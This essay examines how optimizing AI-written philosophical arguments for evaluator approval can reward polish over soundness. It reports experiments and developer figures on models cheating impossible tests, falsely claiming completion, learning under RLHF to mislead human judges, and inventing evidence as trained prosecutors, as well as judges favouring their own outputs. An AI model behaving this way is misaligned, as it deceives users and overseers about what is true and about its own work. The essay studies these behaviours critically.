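# Limiting how far AI-written philosophy is optimized for its evaluators' approval

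## What goes wrong when a philosophical argument is as hard to check as to write?

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write philosophical arguments, objections and replies far faster than anyone can read them carefully. Some academics already use them for this. In *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers* (2026), a post on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, the philosopher Dan Kaufman complains that a number of colleagues are "actively embracing AI in their research" and that others make excuses for them. Anyone who uses a model this way has to decide which arguments to keep, and anyone who trains one has to decide which outputs to encourage. Both decisions usually rest on somebody's opinion of the argument.

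A philosopher who wants to know whether it is wrong to use pigs in medical experiments might ask a model for twenty arguments, read them all, and keep the one she finds most convincing. She could test twenty computer programs by running them, but she can't test the arguments that way. No later event will show that she picked well, or that a draft she dropped because it was clumsy was the better argument. Her colleagues may object to her choice, but they too will be judging by reading and thinking.

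She wants the drafts to be sound, where soundness is how far an argument gives good reason to accept its conclusion. (Logicians use the word more narrowly, for a valid argument with true premises.) But she has to rely on evaluator approval, the score, ranking or verdict that a person or another AI model gives an argument. Approval and soundness overlap, but a draft can also win approval by being fluent or confident, or by flattering what the reader already believed. Approval error is the part of approval that soundness does not explain.

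Keeping the winner out of twenty drafts is best-of-n selection, which keeps whichever of n drafts the evaluator scores highest. A single draft's polish might still have misled the philosopher, but nobody would have chosen the draft for its polish. When she picks from twenty, she selects for both soundness and polish, and mostly for polish if the drafts differ little in soundness and a lot in polish.

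Training on approval has a similar but lasting effect. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model produces outputs, each output receives a numerical reward, and training makes outputs with a high reward more likely in future. People cannot score millions of outputs by hand, so developers often train a second model, called a reward model, on a sample of human verdicts to predict what people would approve of, and use its predictions as the reward. A reward model can also do the scoring in best-of-n selection. The model being trained therefore learns to score well on a prediction of approval, and approval is itself an imperfect sign of soundness.

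This is an instance of Goodhart's law (named after the economist Charles Goodhart), the principle that once people select or train on a measure, it stops tracking what they wanted it to measure. An exam may test pupils' knowledge fairly until their teachers start teaching to the exam. Goodhart pressure is how strongly a selection or training process pushes outputs toward a high score on an imperfect measure. Picking the better of two drafts applies a little of this pressure, while a long run of RL against a reward model can apply a great deal.

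### Fields where something else settles the matter

Mathematicians and programmers have a milder form of this problem because they don't have to rely only on a reader's impression. A proof checker, a program that verifies each step of a formal proof, will reject an invalid proof however elegantly it reads. Code has to pass its tests, and although models sometimes learn to cheat on tests, someone can inspect the code and show that it cheats.

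Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic and writes in a personal capacity, sorted fields along these lines in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). (Alignment research tries to get AI systems to behave as people intend.) In what he calls "number go up" domains, people mostly ask whether a crisp metric improved, such as how well a model predicts internet text. In "normal science", which for him includes physics and biology, they ask fuzzier questions, such as whether an experiment was any good or whether a hypothesis fits the rest of the data, but experiments still weed out bad ideas over time. He also puts mathematics here, because people have a good record of checking proofs even without software. In "conceptual research", the only way to evaluate the work is to think and argue about it. His paradigm cases are philosophy, futurism and some kinds of political debate.

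Carlsmith classifies research by how people can check it, regardless of the kind of thinking that went into it. Relativity was a major conceptual breakthrough, but it does not count as conceptual research by this standard, because physicists could test its predictions and check its mathematics.

Carlsmith considers humanity's record at evaluating conceptual research fairly weak, citing how widespread and stubborn disagreement is in these fields. He grants that analytic philosophers often agree about which work is good, even where they disagree about the answers. That should reassure someone who wants an AI model to write a competent paper, but it is less help to the philosopher who wants to know which of the pig arguments to believe.

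Philosophy is harder to check than futurism, although the two share a category. A forecast about 2030 can be checked in 2030, and until then a developer can score a model on shorter forecasts or on older ones whose outcomes are known. In a later essay, *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith points out that ethics never provides this kind of feedback. People can observe how moral opinion shifts and where it settles, but they can't observe whether the settled opinion is right.

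One part of philosophy does have something like a checker. In *Can AI make advancements in moral philosophy by writing proofs?* (2026), Michael Dickens drew attention to formal proofs in ethics, such as Gustaf Arrhenius's theorem that no ranking of possible populations can satisfy every condition on a short list of plausible ones. A trained reader can verify such a proof line by line. But the proof establishes only that one must either give up a condition or accept an unwelcome conclusion, and it doesn't help in deciding which.

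Dickens also asked Claude for three new impossibility proofs. He judged one somewhat interesting and the other two uninteresting, one of them because it was a trivial special case of a theorem Amartya Sen published in 1970. The test was very small, and Dickens checked the proofs only quickly. But even when a proof is valid, someone has to judge whether the result is worth having, and that is again a matter of opinion. A reader who replied to the post guessed that maybe 10% of papers in analytic philosophy contain a proof. If that is roughly right, most papers in the field don't have even a proof whose logic could be checked.

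### Training on what philosophers approve of

The obvious way to make a model better at philosophy is to have professional philosophers grade its arguments and use the grades as the reward in RL. This should work up to a point, because philosophers are good at spotting a premise that assumes the conclusion, or a word that changes meaning halfway through, and the model will learn to avoid both. But the reward depends only on the grade, so when an unsound argument gets a high grade, training makes similar arguments more likely, just as it would for a sound one. With enough of this training, the model learns what sounds right to philosophers.

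Dickens is interested in AI philosophy but raises a version of this worry about it. Training a model to be better at philosophy might make it better at persuading people of wrong positions, and the damage would be hard to notice because right positions are hard to tell from wrong ones. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports that models can promote falsehood as well as truth. The researchers in that study knew which claims were true, but nobody has an agreed set of correct answers for checking a moral argument.

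In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute examine what happens to the mistakes under this kind of training. Their immediate concern is with AI agents that do alignment research. They distinguish crisp tasks, where success is verifiable and experts agree, from fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria. Many fuzzy tasks cause no trouble. For example, people reliably recognise a picture of a bus, even though it is hard to specify exactly what makes it one. The authors worry about the tasks they call hard to supervise, on which human judgment is systematically flawed.

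On those tasks, training on human feedback pushes the model toward work that looks correct to the judges. If the judges notice a kind of mistake, the model loses reward for it and makes it less often. If they don't notice it, training does nothing to discourage it, and even encourages it if it makes the work more impressive. The errors that remain therefore tend to be ones the judges miss.

Suppose a model's drafts contain 100 crude mistakes and 100 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90 of the crude ones but only 10 of the subtle ones. They have caught half of all the mistakes. If training then removes every mistake they caught and adds no new ones, the drafts improve, but 90 of the remaining 100 mistakes are subtle. Reviewers with the same abilities would catch only 18 of the 100. Finding few mistakes in the new drafts is therefore much weaker evidence that they contain few than it would have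 been for the old drafts.

All of this can happen without scheming, which Bowkis and colleagues define as covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. They suspect that further training could make the remaining errors harder and harder to spot. They also give other reasons to expect hidden errors in AI-written research. Models may make mistakes unlike human ones, which reviewers do not think to look for. Models that share training data may also make the same mistakes, so a philosopher who asks a second model to check the first may get a less independent opinion than she supposes.

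Bowkis and colleagues argue for this concentration of errors but do not measure it. Their examples of current misbehaviour come from tasks with clear answers: compelling but false mathematical proofs, and coding tasks that were impossible to complete. According to developers' reports from 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests on impossible tasks 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished such a task in 29% of samples. These figures show that models sometimes fake success on tasks they cannot complete. They are weak evidence of how often this happens in philosophy, and developers could measure it only because someone could establish that the tasks were impossible.

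Human research contains hidden errors too, and scientists usually correct them by iteration. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light, until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 led them to abandon it. Bowkis and colleagues fear that in alignment the correction could come too late, after someone has deployed a dangerous system. In philosophy, errors may never be corrected, or may be corrected only through more philosophy.

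The blogger Bentham's Bulldog is more hopeful. *Can AI do philosophy?* accepts that the answers to philosophical questions are generally unverifiable but holds that people can recognise good philosophy above their own level. It is easier to see that the moral philosopher Derek Parfit was doing excellent work than to do work of that quality. So philosophers could grade AI models on competence, whether or not they agree with the conclusions, and produce models somewhat better than themselves. Philosophers have also rejected some mistaken doctrines without experiments. Bentham's Bulldog cites logical positivism, which treated unverifiable claims outside logic and mathematics as meaningless.

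This is a fair reply to the claim that judging philosophy is hopeless, but a weaker reply to the argument from training. Readers learned to recognise good philosophy from human authors, who had not been tuned over thousands of rounds to score well with those readers. Recognising competence may not be enough either. Bentham's Bulldog allows that the ideal Kantian and the ideal utilitarian might be equally good philosophers, in which case grading them on competence would not favour either one.

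Human philosophers also write to please referees, but their readers usually have evidence besides the text. Carlsmith gives the example of a detective who believes Bob's alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because Bob could hardly have made all that up. If Bob could have, the detail would prove very little. Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher at the University of California, Riverside, similarly argues in Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026) that if an expert human wrote a text, that is some evidence that the view in it deserves thought, and more evidence than if a language model had written it. The philosopher with twenty AI drafts has lost most of that evidence and has to rely more on her reaction to the words.

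### If there is no right answer

At least in ethics, there may be no fact, independent of what people think, about whether an argument is sound. The discussion so far has assumed there is. Carlsmith uses the pig experiments as an example of a question that may have no single correct answer. People might extend their existing moral practices to the case in several ways that lead to different verdicts, and there may be no fact that makes one of them correct. They might still care a great deal that the practices be extended in their way, even if they could not say what their way is.

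For this reason Carlsmith speaks of "human-like philosophy", the sort of philosophy humans would endorse on reflection. He leaves open whether it is also correct in some absolute sense. Teaching it to an AI model might be less like teaching mathematics and more like bringing someone up in a culture. Different people might endorse different things even after reflection, and Carlsmith does not try to settle whose philosophy to teach. On this reading, an argument is sound to the extent that careful people would endorse it on reflection.

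Even if there is no fact about the pigs beyond what people would accept, approval error remains, because accepting an argument now is different from endorsing it on reflection. The philosopher gives her verdict in an afternoon. After a month, having heard the best replies, she might notice that the winning draft moved her mainly by its vivid description of the animals, and take the verdict back. Approval error in this case is the gap between those two verdicts, and selecting or training on the first one widens the gap in the same way as before.

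In discussing manipulation, Carlsmith imagines a very capable AI that can predict that a person will answer a question differently depending on how the AI presents it. The person's approval would then mostly reflect the presentation. Carlsmith expects advanced AI to be able to do human-like philosophy eventually, but he is more concerned about whether it will be disposed to. Rewarding whatever a reader likes at first sight seems a poor way to instil that disposition.

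Bentham's Bulldog draws nearly the opposite lesson. If the truth in some domain consists of facts about human attitudes, AI should find it easier to discover, because we can verify what people would care about under given conditions. This argument has some merit. A researcher can ask the philosopher again a month later, and there is no comparable way to consult a moral fact that is independent of everyone's attitudes. But a month is far short of full reflection, and if the philosopher spent it discussing pigs with the model that wrote the drafts, her second verdict could have the same fault as her first.

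### Ways to reduce the pressure

The four main remedies can be combined. People can stop picking the best of many drafts, so that they are less likely to choose an argument for its polish. Developers can reward calibrated uncertainty, meaning stated probabilities that match how often the claims turn out true, so that a model gains nothing by sounding too sure. Evaluators can score the reasoning but not the conclusion, so that a model earns no credit for telling them what they already believe. They can also ask for the strongest opposing case before giving a verdict, which may expose weaknesses they would have missed.

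## How well can people and AI models judge philosophical arguments?

How much the four remedies can achieve depends on how reliably evaluators can judge arguments, because each remedy relies on somebody's judgment at some point. If the philosopher with twenty drafts could always tell sound arguments from unsound ones, she could safely keep her favourite. If her approval had nothing to do with soundness, the remedies would be useless. Her actual reliability is somewhere between these extremes.

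### Is it easier to recognise a good argument than to write one?

People can often recognise good work that they could not have produced. Carlsmith wants to use this gap to teach AI models human-like philosophy, by having the best available philosophers evaluate a model's reasoning even when none of them could have come up with it. Defenders of the gap claim only that evaluating is easier than producing, not that it is easy. Cryptographers have trusted ciphers that later turned out to be weak, but checking that a described attack on a cipher works is still much easier than inventing the attack.

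Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, doubts even this example because he counts the effort of learning to judge. Cryptographers had to discover which attacks a cipher must withstand, and he guesses that designing AES, a widely used modern cipher, took perhaps a tenth of that effort. Cryptographers still have no proof that AES is secure.

People have to learn to spot a kind of mistake only once. A philosopher who has learned to notice when a word changes meaning halfway through an argument can look for it in every argument she reads afterwards. So judging an argument should be easiest, relative to writing one, when the mistakes are familiar. Unfortunately, training on approval removes those mistakes first.

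John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, thinks evaluation is easy only where people have found an exact formulation of what they are looking for, as mathematicians have with proof. Elsewhere evaluators rely on their impressions of the work, and a search for high scores will find work that makes a good impression. He also reports that when he asks a language model whether a piece of theory is missing anything, he can usually check whether a gap it names is real, but he has no way to check an answer that nothing is missing.

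I think this asymmetry explains much of the disagreement.

The philosopher can usually confirm that a particular objection to her favourite draft succeeds, which is easier than finding the objection. To call the draft sound, she has to conclude that no good objection exists, including any that nobody has raised, and that may be about as hard as doing the philosophy.

In *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* (2024), Dai compared AI-written philosophy to AI-generated pictures of hands, which at the time often had four or six fingers. Anyone could see the mistake, so developers got quick feedback, and Dai later noted that the hands had become much better. He doesn't expect the same correction in philosophy, because it is hard to tell how well a model is doing and nobody has a good explicit account of the principles involved. Wentworth suggested in a comment that the same generators' landscapes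 might be just as bad, and that people aren't tuned to notice. If he is right, an AI-written argument could look better than it is in the respects that readers are worst at judging.

Another commenter asked why philosophy should be a special case, since economic policies can also look good but be bad, and expected people to notice if their AI models were philosophically incompetent and refuse to hand power to them. Dai answered that societies can probably recover from bad economic policies, and that AI models optimised for persuasion may produce bad arguments that people don't know how to resist. People do notice clumsy philosophy, so the commenter's point holds there, but it is less reassuring about a model that has learned to seem competent.

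Dai hopes for progress in metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophical reasoning is and why it works. A good enough theory might let someone build a checker for philosophical arguments, like the proof checkers mathematicians use. Such a theory may not be necessary, since mathematicians judged proofs well for some two thousand years before anyone had a formal theory of proof. But they also largely agreed on which proofs worked, and philosophers agree much less about arguments.

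A philosophical theory can survive many refutations because no experiment can rule it out. One philosopher complained on Leiter Reports that functionalism, the view that mental states are defined by what they do rather than what they are made of, was "a dead letter" until enthusiasm for AI revived it. Philosophers may have forgotten the refutations, or the refutations may never have been any good, and no experiment will show which.

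The Oxford philosopher Timothy Williamson is more optimistic about the discipline. According to *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (2026), he regards philosophy as a non-natural science, like mathematics or computer science. The comparison shows that a field can do without experiments, but not that philosophers have anything as reliable as proof.

### How reliable are expert philosophers?

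Even without an answer key, researchers can look for signs of unreliability by checking whether experts disagree with one another and whether an expert's verdict changes for irrelevant reasons.

The best evidence on how much philosophers agree comes from the PhilPapers surveys. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023) reports the 2020 survey, which put 100 questions to 1,785 English-speaking philosophers. One question was about Newcomb's problem, in which a person can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box containing a thousand dollars. A nearly perfect predictor has already put a million dollars in the closed box if it predicted that the person would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that they would take both. About 39% of respondents would take both boxes and 31% only the closed one, so if there is a right answer, at least 31%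 of respondents have it wrong.

The main arguments on both sides are short, and philosophers have known them for decades. In the 2009 round, those who would take both boxes outnumbered the others by about three to two, and in 2020 by about five to four. The two rounds sampled somewhat different groups, so this may not be a real shift, but philosophers clearly did not converge on an answer.

Specialists agree a little more than philosophers in general. In the 2020 survey, 52% of philosophers accepted or leaned toward physicalism, the view that everything is physical. Among philosophers of mind, 60% did, as Masley notes in *Ideas from philosophy I use to think about AI*. The specialists may have judged the arguments better, or physicalists may be more likely to go into philosophy of mind.

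In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, Dai concluded from this kind of disagreement that much of human philosophy must be wrong. That seems right, but it doesn't follow that philosophers can't spot a bad argument. Two philosophers may agree on which arguments fail and still weigh the remaining ones differently. The surveys recorded philosophers' conclusions, but grading drafts requires skill at judging arguments.

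For *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested whether people's moral judgments change with the order in which scenarios are presented, which shouldn't matter. They gave the scenarios to professional philosophers, other academics and non-academics. In some, saving several people would mean one person's death. The order shifted the philosophers' judgments about as much as everyone else's. It also affected which general principles the philosophers later endorsed, including the doctrine of double effect, which holds that causing harm as a side effect can be permissible where causing it as a means is not.

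Their follow-up, *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015), added a test of framing. Some participants read how many lives a disease programme would save, and others read how many people would die under the same programme. Framing and order affected philosophers no less than other academics. Making participants pause and consider other ways of describing the case did not reduce these effects, and philosophers who called themselves experts on these issues were no less affected.

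These experiments tested verdicts on cases, and a philosopher reading a full argument has more information. But arguments in ethics often take such verdicts as premises. A draft about the pigs might begin with an experiment on a human infant, and the reader's reaction to the infant could affect what she says about the pigs. If the order of examples sways her, and the twenty drafts use different orders, her favourite will tend to be one with a favourable order, even if no one planned it. Asking her to be more careful may not fix the problem, because neither order is clearly correct.

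A third study tested whether experts could tell a philosopher's answers from a model's. In *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023), Eric Schwitzgebel, David Schwitzgebel and Anna Strasser trained OpenAI's GPT-3 further on the writings of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They asked Dennett ten questions and collected four answers to each from the model. Participants then tried to pick Dennett's answer out of the five. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time, and the researchers had expected experts on Dennett's work to reach 80%. The 25 experts were right 51% of the time. On two questions, they chose one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's.

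The experts were judging who wrote each answer, so the result is weak evidence about whether they would catch a bad argument. A model's answer could have been sound and Dennett's own mistaken. The result does show that writing like a particular philosopher requires much less than thinking like one, and GPT-3 was a weak model by 2026 standards. The researchers also did not pick out the model's best answers. If they had generated a hundred per question and kept those that fooled a test panel, the experts would presumably have done worse.

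Ordinary readers seem to like AI moral advice. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o answered 50 dilemmas from The Ethicist, the New York Times advice column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. The 900 American participants rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's.

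These ratings measure approval, and the study had no separate measure of whether the advice was good. GPT-4o's advice may have been better than Appiah's, or it may have been smoother. In either case, a developer who relied on the ratings to choose between them as a source of moral arguments would choose GPT-4o.

None of the four studies planted a bad argument and counted how many philosophers caught it. Carlsmith has proposed a similar test, in which researchers would deliberately write subtly bad philosophical arguments and look for readers who miss the flaw. There is good evidence that experts' verdicts are unstable and that fluent text can impress people. But until someone runs such a test on a large scale, there will be little evidence on how often careful experts miss the flaw in an unsound argument.

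### AI models as judges

Models have biases when they judge writing, and the most troublesome is that they favor their own. This matters because the philosopher may want a model to rank twenty drafts rather than spend an afternoon reading them.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks that staff at the research group Epoch AI do themselves. None of the models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, and the models preferred their own output to human work that Epoch's staff, grading by hand, judged better by that standard. In philosophy, one could object that the human graders were biased instead of the models.

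Researchers can still detect self-preference without knowing which essay is better. If two models each rank their own essay above the other's, at least one of them is wrong. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports that Jinming Yang and colleagues compared 20 models and found that greater capability did not reduce self-preference and could make it worse.

An earlier experiment suggests that models favour their own writing partly because they recognise it. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng had models evaluate summaries of news articles. The better a model was at recognising its own summaries, the more it favoured them, even though human readers rated the summaries about equal. If the same happens with arguments, hiding the author's name will not help, since the model can recognise the style.

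Models can also mistake length for quality. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, took 23 answers that contained lists and padded them with reworded copies of the same items. GPT-3.5 preferred the padded version in 21 cases and GPT-4 in two. Developers can evidently train away the crudest form of this bias. The bias would be harder to remove in philosophy, where a longer argument may be better because it answers more objections, or may seem to answer them while only restating the original claim.

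A confident tone has a similar effect. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether phrases about how sure the writer was changed the scores that models gave to answers. All the judges tested, including GPT-4o, gave lower scores to answers with such phrases, especially phrases that expressed doubt. On a factual question, researchers can see that this is a mistake, because the answer is equally correct with or without the phrase. In philosophy, the doubt is often part of what makes an argument sound. A judge with this bias would prefer a draft that claims to have proved that pig experiments are wrong over one that gives good reasons to think so.

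### What changes when a model replaces the human judge

AI models avoid some human errors in judging written work but make others. Matthew Braham, a philosopher commenting on Daily Nous, had Claude mark 49 students' short answers to a question on his ethics exam, using a marking scheme based on his lectures. He thought it did better than he had, because he had been lenient with neat handwriting, harsh with messy handwriting, and inconsistent as he got tired. But in a later round of marking, Claude gave nearly identical wording for three different scripts and reported that it had probably mixed them up, a mistake Braham would be unlikely to make. This is one person's report, on questions with fairly definite answers.

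If a developer uses an AI model's verdicts to select drafts or train the model that writes them, the drafts will shift toward whatever the judging model scores highly, just as they do with a human grader.

A philosopher could accept an argument only if both she and an AI model approve it. Suppose each of them approves 20% of unsound arguments. If their mistakes are independent, only 4% of unsound arguments will pass both checks. If they make exactly the same mistakes, 20% will still pass, and she will feel more confident for having consulted the model. Some overlap is likely, because models learn from human writing and often from human ratings.

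Using several models has the same weakness. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models both answered wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked wrong answers at random on a question with four options, they would have matched a third of the time. The researchers could measure this overlap only because they knew the correct answers.

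How well models can judge philosophy matters for a plan that Bentham's Bulldog calls the escalating ladder. Philosophers would train models by grading their competence, those models would grade the next generation, and so on. At each step, the judge would only have to recognise philosophy that is slightly better than its own. Developers could run several ladders and trust the conclusions on which the ladders converge.

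Bentham's Bulldog admits that the ladder may stop working at some level, where judges can no longer recognise work better than their own. A more immediate problem is that the first judges' biases can be passed up the ladder. If the first philosophers like confident prose, they will produce models that write confidently and favour confident prose when grading the next models. Convergence between ladders would be impressive if their errors were independent, but ladders that start from the same literature and the same profession could converge on a shared mistake.

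### Does it matter who wrote the argument?

So far the judges have had only the text. Schwitzgebel argued in July 2026 that an expert human author counts in a text's favour. His reason is that an argument gives readers evidence for a view, while facts about its author give them evidence about how good the argument is likely to be, which he calls evidence about evidence.

He grants that a sound argument is sound whoever wrote it. But readers have limited time and can't check every detail outside their own specialism, so they need some guide to what deserves attention and how far to trust it. He thinks an expert's choice of words reflects sensitivities the expert may not be aware of. Someone who merely approves a model's text does not supply these, because it is easy to agree and let an approximate word stand. He concludes that philosophy journals should reject AI-written submissions, though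 he does not object to all use of AI in philosophical writing.

A commenter on Daily Nous who had Claude continue a half-written paper sometimes found a passage hard to follow, and realised there was no guarantee it made sense. The commenter had always assumed that a difficult passage by a human author would be worth the effort.

The main reply in the same discussion is that authorship matters much less once a paper is published. Dale Miller agreed that a human author is a useful sign when he comes across an unpublished paper online. But he said that publication in the journal *Ethics* is such strong evidence of quality that human authorship adds little. A critic answered that published papers vary greatly, even in top journals, and that the author has usually thought about the topic far more than the referees have. Miller accepted this for authors whose work he knows, but he was less sure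 that it gives him a reason to prefer a paper by a human he has never heard of over one by an AI.

Miller's reply works as long as referees receive papers at a normal rate. But in BMJ's *Why journal editors should stop policing authorship* (2026), an editor of the journal *Bioethics* describes some authors sending in two or three article-length manuscripts a week. Suppose referees wrongly accept one unsound paper in twenty. An author who submits two unsound papers a week would publish about five of them a year. Each acceptance is weaker evidence of a sound paper than it was when the same author wrote two papers a year, because the author has in effect used the referees for best-of-n selection.

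Schwitzgebel's proposal would be hard to enforce, though, because editors often can't tell whether a person or an AI wrote a paper. Eli Alshanetsky, who agrees with him about the value of an expert's words, warned that a formal requirement of human authorship would rest on pledges and on editors' hunches about style. In *Academic journals' AI policies fail to curb the surge in AI-assisted academic writing* (2025), He and Bu found that only 76 of about 75,000 papers disclosed any use of AI. A rule against AI-written papers would therefore mostly catch authors who are honest about it, and the remaining papers would seem more human-written than they are.

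## What happens when models are trained to win approval?

Evaluators' biases matter most when a developer trains a model on their verdicts. Nobody can directly measure whether this training makes philosophical arguments worse, so researchers have mostly studied its effects on tasks such as reading comprehension and criminal trials, where they can check answers against a text or claims against evidence.

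### Approval without correctness

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes an early test of whether ordinary training on human approval teaches a model to mislead people, even though nobody tells it to. The experiment used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward is based on human verdicts. One model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Another wrote Python programs.

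For the reading questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one built from people's verdicts on such answers and one from the general preferences of chatbot users. For the programs, they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own. After the training, 35 people judged answers to the reading questions, with three minutes for each, and ten students judged programs, with ten minutes for each. The judges earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an output came from before or after the training.

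| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Share of wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model built from verdicts on such answers | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model built from chatbot users' preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

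The outputs hardly became more correct. This is overoptimization, the stage at which the measured score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. In the first setup, the evaluators did worse than chance on a two-way choice.

Before training, a model defending a wrong answer might begin by arguing for A and end by arguing for B, which evaluators noticed. After training, its arguments were consistent, its invented quotations and statistics were more convincing, and its mistakes about cause and effect were subtler. The programs it wrote were also harder to read, and incorrect ones often passed every test the evaluators wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models improved at the tasks and misled people far less often.

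Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the original paper's code and found what they consider major bugs. In the reading task, the reward model did not receive the passage, so it could not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The model being trained received only the start of the passage, which GPT-4o judged too little to settle the question in at least 86% of cases. When they reran the original setup, the model learned to give the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

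They then gave both models the full passage and switched to a newer model with room for it. Accuracy now rose from 49% to 72% during training, along with the reward, they report on ICLR Blogposts. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They reran only one of the three setups and did not repeat the study with human evaluators.

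In the second version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues reply that hiding the passage from the reward model was realistic, because people with little time cannot check a long article for every answer. That is true of many evaluators, but the original paper did not mention hiding the passage and presented the setup as standard practice. Its figures are therefore a poor guide to what well-run training does.

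The easiest way for the model to win approval was to be right in the version where the judge had the passage, but it could do no better than sound right when the judge had only the argument. The philosopher reading drafts about pig experiments is somewhere in between. She can check whether a conclusion follows and whether a draft quotes Kant correctly, but she can't find out whether a moral premise is true by consulting a passage.

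### Rewarding a model for changing a juror's mind

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, studied a more direct case, in which models were rewarded almost entirely for persuasion. They trained small models to act as prosecutors in cases from 1674 to 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. Each of the 1,221 cases came with a list of evidence, so the researchers could check every claim against it. Most persuasion experiments let a model bring in any fact, which makes it hard to tell which ones it made up.

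The juror was a larger AI model that could not see the list. The prosecutor addressed it three times, and after each speech the juror gave a probability that the defendant was guilty. A neutral juror started at 0.5, and a stubborn one, instructed to demand overwhelming evidence, started at 0.1. The prosecutor's reward was the rise in this probability over the whole trial, plus a small bonus for using the right format. It was instructed to be honest but lost no reward for dishonesty.

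Wei and colleagues trained the prosecutors on 1,121 cases and tested them on the other 100. Against the stubborn juror, a model with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) produced an average shift of 0.49 before training and 0.86 after. A model with 8 billion parameters went from 0.37 to 0.86. This juror started at 0.1, so the trained models left it about 96% sure of guilt on average across all the test cases, including those with weaker evidence.

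Invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. In one case, two men were accused of stealing a sailor's bag of clothes. After training, the 4B model told the juror about a handwritten note and "a public-house surveillance video". Neither was on the list, and the video could not have existed. The model also said the bag had been in a room only one of the defendants could enter, although a constable had testified that the key was on the outside of the door.

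To track such behaviour, the researchers had an AI model check every trial for 42 persuasion strategies. They counted 31 as legitimate, including logical appeals and citing experts, and 11 as illegitimate. Some illegitimate strategies distort the facts, for example by inventing evidence, and others are coercive, such as telling the juror what probability to settle on. After training, the prosecutors used over 25% more kinds of illegitimate strategy per trial.

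The 4B model invented evidence more often when it was trained against a more sceptical juror. It ended up doing so in nearly all trials, compared with 73% when it was trained against the neutral juror. Similarly, a demanding referee who cannot check an author's claims may reward stronger claims instead of protecting the journal from bad arguments.

After the training, the same models also invented substantially more in tasks they had not been trained on. Wei and colleagues tested them as a seller trying to get a buyer to view a house and as a nutritionist advising a patient, and found the increase in both roles.

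### Why training favoured the illegitimate strategies

Wei and colleagues tested whether only misleading strategies worked on the juror. Using 8,800 trials, they measured how strongly each strategy was associated with a higher final probability of guilt. They first adjusted for how easy each case was to win and how persuasive each prompt and model was in general.

The strategies most strongly associated with success included inventing evidence, distorting it and telling the juror what to believe. But several legitimate strategies, including logical appeals, were also associated with larger shifts in the juror's belief. The prosecutor's reward didn't depend on whether its methods were legitimate, so the researchers conclude that training could favour whichever successful strategies were easiest to find and exploit.

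That explanation is plausible, though they did not measure how easy each strategy was to find. A prosecutor arguing well from real evidence has to work out, for example, what a locked door implies about who moved a bag. Inventing a confession takes less work and suits any case. Fabrication was also helped by telling the juror that any evidence the prosecutor revealed was always true, so an invented note counted as much as a real one, and there was no defence lawyer to object. Fabrication would presumably be less effective with readers who can look things up.

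The prosecutors did not always know that the claims they invented were false. When the researchers asked the models whether these claims were true, the models became worse at recognising the inventions as training went on, even though the inventions became easier to recognise as false. The models also made more mistakes when asked in the middle of the trial than when asked outside it. A philosopher who asks a model whether its own argument has a flaw may therefore get a reassuring but mistaken answer, especially if she asks in the same conversation.

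### Which safeguards worked

Wei and colleagues first put definitions of all 42 strategies in the prosecutor's instructions and forbade the 11 illegitimate ones. Before any RL, this reduced the number of illegitimate strategies per trial by 6.2% for the 4B model and 13.8% for the 8B model. Training the models first on 614 clean transcripts reduced it further. The largest reduction, 45.1%, was for the 4B model trained on transcripts written by GPT-5.4-mini, a stronger model.

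Much of this improvement disappeared once the researchers began rewarding the prosecutors only for the juror's belief. In some examples, the model correctly noted in its written reasoning which strategies were off limits, then used them in its speech.

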